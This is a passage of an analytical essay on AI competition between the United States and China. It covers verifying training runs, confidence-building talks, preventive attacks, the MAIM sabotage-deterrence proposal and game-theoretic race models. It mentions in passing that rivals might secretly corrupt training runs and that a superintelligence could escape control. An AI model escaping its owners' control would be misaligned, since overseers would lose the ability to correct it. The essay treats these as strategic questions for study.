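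If that knowledge raises D's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.65, an attack is worth 0.65 × 200 − 10 = 120 to D. The two sides then need a total of 190, and there is 200 to divide, so a deal is possible. If the knowledge raises D's chance to 0.75, an attack is worth 140 to D and the two sides need 210, which is more than there is to divide. R then has to refuse inspections even if it is not arming.

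Coe and Vaynman prove that without this side effect, some level of inspection would always support a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. They think the trade-off helps explain why Iraq obstructed inspectors after 1991. Saddam Hussein believed that the United States would use their findings to overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its weaknesses. But the great powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

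How much secret information an inspection reveals depends on what inspectors have to look for. They can check a ban on producing fissile material by visiting a few large plants, but to check a ban on turning the material into bombs, they might have to search military bases, because that work is small in scale and easy to disguise.

Counting AI chips is more like visiting the plants. Kreps suggests tracking compute, auditing hardware and measuring energy use, none of which requires anyone to read a model's code. A rival would learn little from a register of large data centers that it couldn't find out from satellite pictures and electricity use. But Brundage argues that a perfect count would not be enough, because a country can use chips in somebody else's data center, the same chips can do many different things, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. He cites a 2025 Wall Street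 Journal report that Chinese AI companies were flying suitcases of hard drives abroad to get around American chip controls.

Finding out what the chips are doing is more like searching for a bomb workshop. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do it without exposing everything. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training, a short code calculated from the model's parameters that nobody can use to recover them. Inspectors would read the records of a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which permitted training run had produced each fingerprint. If a secret run used 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

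The sample cannot include chips that the developer never declared, so inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory. The developer's explanation might also be false. To check it, somebody has to repeat part of the training on a computer that both sides trust, and the trade-off returns at this last step because the check uses the real data and parameters.

The risk that inspections will expose secrets is also more severe for AI than for nuclear technology. An inspector who copies a model's parameters has the model itself, whereas an inspector at an enrichment plant might learn how to bomb the plant but could not leave with a bomb. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an AI agency modelled on the IAEA could not work, because checking models would mean disclosing algorithms, data and plans for using them. Brundage is more hopeful that researchers can design audits that reveal only whether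 a developer is complying.

Brundage's hope seems justified for large data centers, since governments already know roughly where most of them are. But for the models themselves, Vaynman and Volpe are right about present methods. Counting chips will also reveal less as algorithms improve, because smaller clusters will be able to train equally good models.

### The American-Chinese dialogue

The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI safety, and in September to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these plans include no enforcement or verification and leave the balance of AI power as it is. She judges them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other. Scott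 Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency".

If an American model broke into a Chinese network during a badly run test, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick message through an incident channel could prevent that dangerous misreading. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, the two governments had not said publicly by the middle of that month who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Even if the channel were well run, neither government would learn from it how strong the other's next model will be.

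AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side can check from outside whether the other is complying, since a weapon with a human in charge can look exactly like one without.

Discussing how to assess advanced models before deployment, a less prominent part of the agenda, could do more to prevent misjudgements of strength. Bessent said on 10 November that the talks would cover it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. If the two countries agreed on tests, each could run them on its own models without handing any over, and would at least know what the other meant by a dangerous result. Each would still have to decide whether to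 believe the other's scores.

The trade-off arises even in US-China talks about AI. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported that former American officials argued in July that the talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials therefore have as good a reason to say little in the talks as Americans have to attend them.

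### Whether a faster race is safer

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before the arrival of AGI, by which she means a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields. During this period, states know that something powerful is coming but not who has what. The longer the period lasts, the more chances they have to miscalculate. She therefore reaches the unusual conclusion that a fast race governments can follow would be safer than a slow one they can't. She also expects AGI to help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or a sanction.

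Her argument depends on governments being able to observe things like test results and the scale of training. She concedes that states may not cooperate, because a state that discloses its progress while its rival hides its own could fall behind.

Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. AI companies in a hurry cut corners on safety. They used to hold a new model for many months before release, but by 2025 the outside testing they described lasted only days or weeks. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to adapt to nuclear weapons, while AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months. A state that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel compelled to strike, even with incomplete information.

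Kreps is right that a shorter period of danger is safer if the monthly risk stays the same. If the risk of a serious crisis were 1% a month, two countries would have a 30% chance of avoiding one for ten years and a 79% chance of avoiding one for two years. But if the faster race raised the monthly risk to 5%, their chance of avoiding a crisis for two years would fall to 29%, and they would have gained nothing. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that Kreps's argument holds only if the period of danger shrinks by a larger factor than the monthly risk grows.

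Speed would probably raise the monthly risk. Visibility reduces private information but does not solve the commitment problem. In Powell's model, a slower shift gives the rising state more years to compensate the declining one. A close race also gives developers more to hide, so speed may destroy the visibility that Kreps wants to combine it with. Visible progress is useful at any speed, and her essay makes a better case for it than for moving fast.

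Kreps and Brundage also disagreed about how much time is left. Kreps put AGI 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task that people do on a computer, better and more cheaply than people do. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's timetable. If he is right, the ambiguous period will be short, and governments have little to gain by shortening it further.

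### A judgement on each comparison

The inputs to AI are no harder to count than those to industry or nuclear weapons, as long as leading models need large data centers. But the AI count is easier to mistake for a measure of power. Two countries with the same number of chips can have very different models, much as two countries with the same steel output can have very different armies.

Rivals can judge a released AI model more easily than any missile, because they can try it. A finished but unreleased model is harder to judge than missiles have been since the first good satellite pictures. A government that fears a sudden power shift cares most about unreleased models, so in the context of preventive war, AI is harder to read than missiles.

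AI gives less warning than missiles did because less time passes between the decision to build it and its use. McNamara thought he could wait for signs of a larger Soviet missile program and still respond in time. But an AI developer can train a better model in months on chips it already owns. Only the construction of new data centers and chip factories gives as much warning as a missile buildup did.

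**Turning inputs into strength.** It is much harder to judge how much strength a country will gain from AI than from nuclear weapons, whose effects nobody doubts. AI is probably not much harder to judge than industrial power, since the standard index of national capabilities is a poor predictor of how disputes end. Rivals also share much of the uncertainty about AI, which is less dangerous than one side knowing something the other doesn't, as long as neither lets hope or fear shape its estimates.

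AI compares worst with factories and missiles when observers try to tell military use from civilian use. This mainly harms arms control, because estimating a rival's general AI strength does not require classifying every use as military or civilian.

**Copying and theft.** Theft also makes AI power harder to read than factories or missiles. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors to make the plutonium. A state that steals an AI model needs only enough chips to run it. A rival could count a state's chips to estimate how widely it could use a stolen model, but couldn't tell from the count whether it had one.

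## Studies and simulations of attacks meant to stop a rival's AI

As far as is publicly known, no state has gone to war over a rival's progress in AI. Evidence on whether one would comes from expert analysis, game models and crisis exercises, all of which have weaknesses. Experts have to argue from older cases, mostly nuclear ones. Modelers choose the payoffs, and a small change in them can shift the predicted outcome from restraint to a race. People in an exercise can recommend an attack without facing retaliation. But this work can still suggest what a government would have to believe before it attacked, and therefore which mistakes about a rival's AI would be dangerous.

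### Beliefs that make an attack more likely

Much of the analysis comes from RAND, an American research institute. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three scenarios in which AGI might lead to preventive war. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

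Bargaining theory suggests a reason for the second finding. Before AGI exists, nobody knows whether a project will succeed or what success would be worth, so an attacker would have to accept certain losses to prevent an uncertain one. A state that already has AGI knows what the system can do and may be able to use it in the attack. The closest precedent weighs against this view, though, because the United States was the only country with atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use force to preserve its monopoly.

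Burdette and Demelash's framework is a set of variables that raise or lower the pressure to attack. In the revised version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the most important variables are beliefs. According to Clark (2025) in the newsletter *Import AI 430*, they conclude that the risk is highest if leaders think AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last.

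In Powell's terms, growth and military advantage make the power shift larger, and rapid change makes it faster. A lasting advantage also gives the declining state more to lose than a brief one, such as the missile gap that American agencies expected.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks anyone who advises governments faces a dilemma, because officials ought to know how powerful AI may become, but believing it could help lead them to attack.

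RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks when they do not know how large or how close the danger is. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much the attacker stands to lose. In 2003 the United States was unsure how great a threat Iraq posed and expected an easy war, so its uncertainty favoured attacking. A government that is equally unsure about a nuclear-armed rival has much more reason to wait.

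Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, also emphasises beliefs in his essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that the AI race can cause a war only if it gives leaders a motive to use force and deterrence then fails. Both depend more on what leaders expect from AGI than on how fast it is really coming. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, a forecast that now looks too slow, but his argument does not depend on that date.

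He advises a country that is leading the race not to oversell the military potential of AGI if its rival feels insecure. He admits that the American government has fairly little influence over this, because companies talk up AGI to attract investment. The advice is sensible if the companies are exaggerating. If they are right, China has enough AI researchers of its own to work that out, and American efforts to play down AGI would look like an attempt to hide something.

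Mueller also points out that China might not want to attack. It could let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work and try to put it to better use. In that case it would want spies in American laboratories, and sabotage would only delay the research it hoped to copy.

Crippling the American AI industry with missiles would take a large attack that nobody could launch anonymously, and the American nuclear arsenal does much to deter one. A cyberattack, a fire at a power station or the murder of a researcher would be harder to trace. Mueller notes that if an attack has almost no downside for the attacker, even a tiny chance of success can make it worth trying. The threat of a similar attack in return may not deter a state that is losing the race, since it might gladly accept damage to its own AI in exchange for damage to the leader's.

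### What nuclear weapons leave to fear

In the same collection, Fearon examines how much a state would really lose if its rival got AGI first. He uses "AGI" for anything from today's models to superintelligence, and argues that none of it is likely to free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To escape that threat, the state would have to destroy its rival's nuclear forces before they could be used, or build a nearly perfect defence.

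A successful first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. A plan with 1,000 independent steps, each of which works 99.9% of the time, succeeds completely only 37% of the time. The attacker would not know its real chance of success. Its rival could also add decoys, or choose where to send its weapons by tossing a coin in private, which no amount of intelligence can predict.

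Fearon thinks defence would be even harder. A perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in the way drugs are. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it is worried about American missile defences.

Fearon therefore doubts that an economic boom driven by AGI would let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He writes that before nuclear weapons, a conflict between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome.

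If this is right, a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to get AGI has less reason to panic, because even a real lead would not threaten its survival. The argument is strong about invasion, but Fearon allows that AGI could still help a state take territory that its rival does not consider vital, or help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also does not know whether one side could find all of its rival's cyber weapons and disable its military communications at the same time, which would give it a great advantage in a conventional war for as long as the effect lasted.

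Another difficulty is that Fearon's own theory of preventive war does not require the declining state to fear an invasion. On AGI, he answers that a nuclear state can resist coercion on vital matters. But a rival with a much larger economy could demand many smaller concessions, none worth a nuclear crisis, that could together amount to a large loss. So nuclear weapons probably reduce the gains from winning the AI race without eliminating them.

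Oscar Delaney reaches a similar view of nuclear weapons in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. He argues that even an early artificial superintelligence (ASI) might be unable to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival realised what was happening and intervened. He also thinks China will probably have time to notice and respond if superintelligence takes months or years to develop. A sudden breakthrough in algorithms could catch China unawares, but that would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

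A rival that has time to respond can use it to bargain, but also to prepare an attack. Steady test scores can hide a change in how a developer makes progress, as OpenAI's pretraining figures suggested.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that AI could upset the balance of power and make a war between great powers more likely. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they propose that states deter one another by threatening sabotage. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would disable the project. They might secretly corrupt a training run or physically damage data centers. Since every state would expect this, none would make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after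 the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

They think a rival would have reason to act whether or not the leading state could control a superintelligence it created, because the system could threaten everyone if it escaped control and everyone but its owner if it obeyed.

MAIM resembles the version of the hidden-arming example in which arming is visible and the threat of an attack is enough to stop a rival from arming. The threat works only if the state making it can see what its rival is doing and recognise when to act. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr finds the proposal weakest on this point. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others, so there would be no obvious point at which to attack. He also thinks intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war.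 He worries that each side would watch the other with near paranoia and might attack because of a misunderstanding.

A threat may work without an exact threshold. Mueller makes the general point that a precise red line lets a rival go right up to it, while a vague one may keep the rival further away. But a vague threshold works only if the rival has some idea of what to avoid, and a developer that cannot predict its next model's abilities could cross the line by accident.

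Mazarr also thinks the threat lacks credibility, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This argument is convincing for missiles but less so for secret sabotage, which might need only a few well-chosen targets. But sabotage is hard to use as a deterrent, because if a state revealed how it could corrupt a rival's training runs, the rival would fix the problem. The state would have to convince the rival that it could carry out the sabotage without showing how.

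His other objection is that a state that moves fast enough could reach superintelligence before anyone attacked, and then prevent any attack. MAIM could therefore encourage the race it is meant to stop. It would also give developers a reason to hide, much as the 2025 strikes left inspectors unable to verify where Iran's enriched uranium was. Mazarr adds that the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because mutual assured destruction kept the peace by ensuring that neither side could gain from striking first, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to do so.

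Instead of MAIM, he suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, gather better intelligence about it and avoid falling far behind. Above all, he wants them to make their societies and AI industries harder to cripple. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to build a more resilient AI industry and better defences against AI-enabled weapons, whoever is winning the AI race.

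Promises not to attack suffer from the commitment problem, and Mazarr accepts that they would not be enough. Resilience is more promising because even a state that does not trust its rival has less reason to attack an industry that would soon recover. But some of the measures Mazarr recommends would make misjudgement more likely. He wants to conceal and disperse parts of the American AI industry, but he also wants each side to know as much as possible about the other. If China hid its data centers for the same reason, American analysts would find it harder to tell how strong China was. Spare power supplies and backup sites would protect the industry without this drawback.

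For now, Mazarr sees little sign that either government is thinking about an attack. American officials believe the United States is ahead. According to most reports he has seen, Chinese experts expect a long competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

### Games between two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two identical countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between careful development and faster, riskier development. One of them is certain to get AGI. The first to get it receives a payoff of A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents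 dangers such as an uncontrollable AI or a war.

Accelerating while the other country is careful raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Since being first is worth A − B more than being second, a country will accelerate against a careful rival if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

As an invented example, suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40, and a careful country has a 30% chance of beating one that accelerates. The left side is then 0.2 × 60 = 12, and each country has the following payoffs.

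| What the countries do | Its payoff if c is 10 | Its payoff if c is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates, the rival is careful | 72 | 67 |
| It is careful, the rival accelerates | 48 | 43 |
| Both accelerate | 60 | 55 |

When c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 60 although they could have had 70. When c is 15, each country wants to accelerate only if the other does. Mutual care and mutual acceleration are then both stable, and the countries need to be confident of each other's restraint to reach the first, which is better for both.

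In a longer version, AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI while they wait. If each must choose one strategy and stick to it, mutual care is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F,

where C is what a country earns per round if both are careful and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. With c at 10, the term in square brackets is 2. If the chance that AGI arrives in any round is 10%, being careful has to pay only 0.22 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, it has to pay 2 more. A belief that AGI is close therefore makes restraint harder to sustain, even when the prize stays the same.

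The countries can also agree to be careful until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the countries can detect cheating, but their model doesn't include hidden progress. Both countries agree on the payoffs and probabilities, and the chance of AGI is the same in every round, so neither can build up a lead that the other fails to notice. They also can't attack each other. The model shows why two countries might race, but not whether one would use force because it misjudged the other.

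*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes the use of force in a game between the United States and China. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but in the simplest version the dominant result is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that might come with AGI, and each addition makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible in the last version, where the dangers of AI to both countries, such as misuse and loss of control, build up over time.

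In MAIM, sabotage is a punishment for seeking dominance, and the threat of it should prevent the race. In Root's simplest game, the two countries compete through sabotage, and both end up poorer. Root's model and the one by Abraham and colleagues also give opposite results on whether repeated play helps or hurts. Tingley's experiment suggests how it can hurt, because players with a longer future had more to lose from a rival that would soon be stronger. The features Root adds to the simplest game do not include uncertainty about how far the rival has already got.

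Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, this can be true only if the shared danger is large enough and each country trusts the other to hold back. Game theory cannot determine how large the danger is, so the modeler has to choose a value, which largely determines the result.

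RAND has also run exercises in which people respond to an imagined AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one called Two Moonshots. The participants discussed what the crisis meant for the United States, with somebody playing the national security adviser. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that beliefs about the prize matter, but the participants' beliefs were not randomly assigned. People who already favour a hard line against China may be more inclined to think a Chinese lead would be disastrous.

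### How sure an attacker would have to be

As in the hidden-arming example, attacking a rival suspected of a secret lead in AI makes sense only if the probability of that lead exceeds what the attacker would lose by attacking, divided by the loss the attack would prevent. But an attack on data centers might fail, and even a successful one would usually only delay the rival, which could rebuild. The loss to be prevented therefore has to be multiplied by the chance that the attack would prevent it.

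Suppose everything the attacking state now has is worth 100. A missile attack on the rival's AI industry carries a 5% chance of a nuclear war in which the attacker would lose everything, which is an expected loss of 5, and the attacker would lose 5 more from other damage. The attack has a 50% chance of preventing the harm the rival's AI would otherwise do to the attacker. With secret sabotage, the attacker would lose only 1, but the chance of success is 10%. These invented values give the following thresholds.

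| Loss if the rival really has the lead | Needed for a missile attack | Needed for sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 15: a weaker economy and less influence | Never worth it | 67% |
| 40: repeated concessions on important matters | 50% | 25% |
| 100: the loss of everything | 20% | 10% |
| 1,000: a disaster for all humanity | 2% | 1% |

Two governments with the same intelligence about their rival may have reason to act differently, depending on how much each expects to lose. A government that expects to lose 15 should not launch missiles even if it is certain that the rival has a lead, while one that expects to lose everything should launch them even if it thinks the lead is probably imaginary.

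If nuclear weapons protect a state from conquest, as Fearon argues, the state loses less from a rival's lead, but the weapons also make an attack more dangerous. If the chance of nuclear war were 20% instead of 5%, the expected loss from a missile attack would be 25, and a government that expected to lose everything would have to be at least 50% sure before attacking.

The last row has the same defect as the "one percent doctrine", which is that almost any suspicion can justify an attack if the imagined loss is large enough. Fearon observes that if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, including one's own, since nobody could trust any government with such power. His argument therefore doesn't support destroying only a rival's laboratories.

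Sabotage has lower thresholds than missiles throughout the table, although it usually fails. This supports Mueller's warning about attacks that do the attacker little harm. But the harm stays small only if the rival does not find out or does not retaliate. If sabotage had a 2% chance of leading to nuclear war, the expected harm to the attacker would rise from 1 to 3, and every threshold in the sabotage column would triple. A government that expected to lose 15 would then have no reason to try it.

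So far the rival's behaviour has been fixed, but a rival can also respond to the threat of attack. In the hidden-arming example, where secret weapons let R take 50 from D, D attacks in 60 of every 100 encounters, and 36 of those attacks hit an R that was not arming. Suppose a secret lead in AI would let R take 100 instead, because R could also reopen what the two had already settled, and nothing else changes. R now has more to gain from arming, so D must attack 80% of the time to discourage it. D also has more to lose, so it is willing to attack when the chance that R is arming is only 20%. D now attacks in 80 of every 100 encounters, and 64 of those attacks hit an R that was not arming. Doubling what R can take therefore makes attacks more common and raises the share that are mistaken from 60% to 80%.

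This assumes that both sides know how large the prize is. If D would lose only 50 when R gains a lead, R arms 40% of the time. Suppose D's spies estimate that rate correctly, but D believes it would lose 100. D then needs only a 20% probability that R is arming to attack, so it attacks every time, even though its information about R is accurate. If D believes it would lose 25, it needs a probability of 80% and never attacks, and R takes 50 from it in 40 encounters out of 100.
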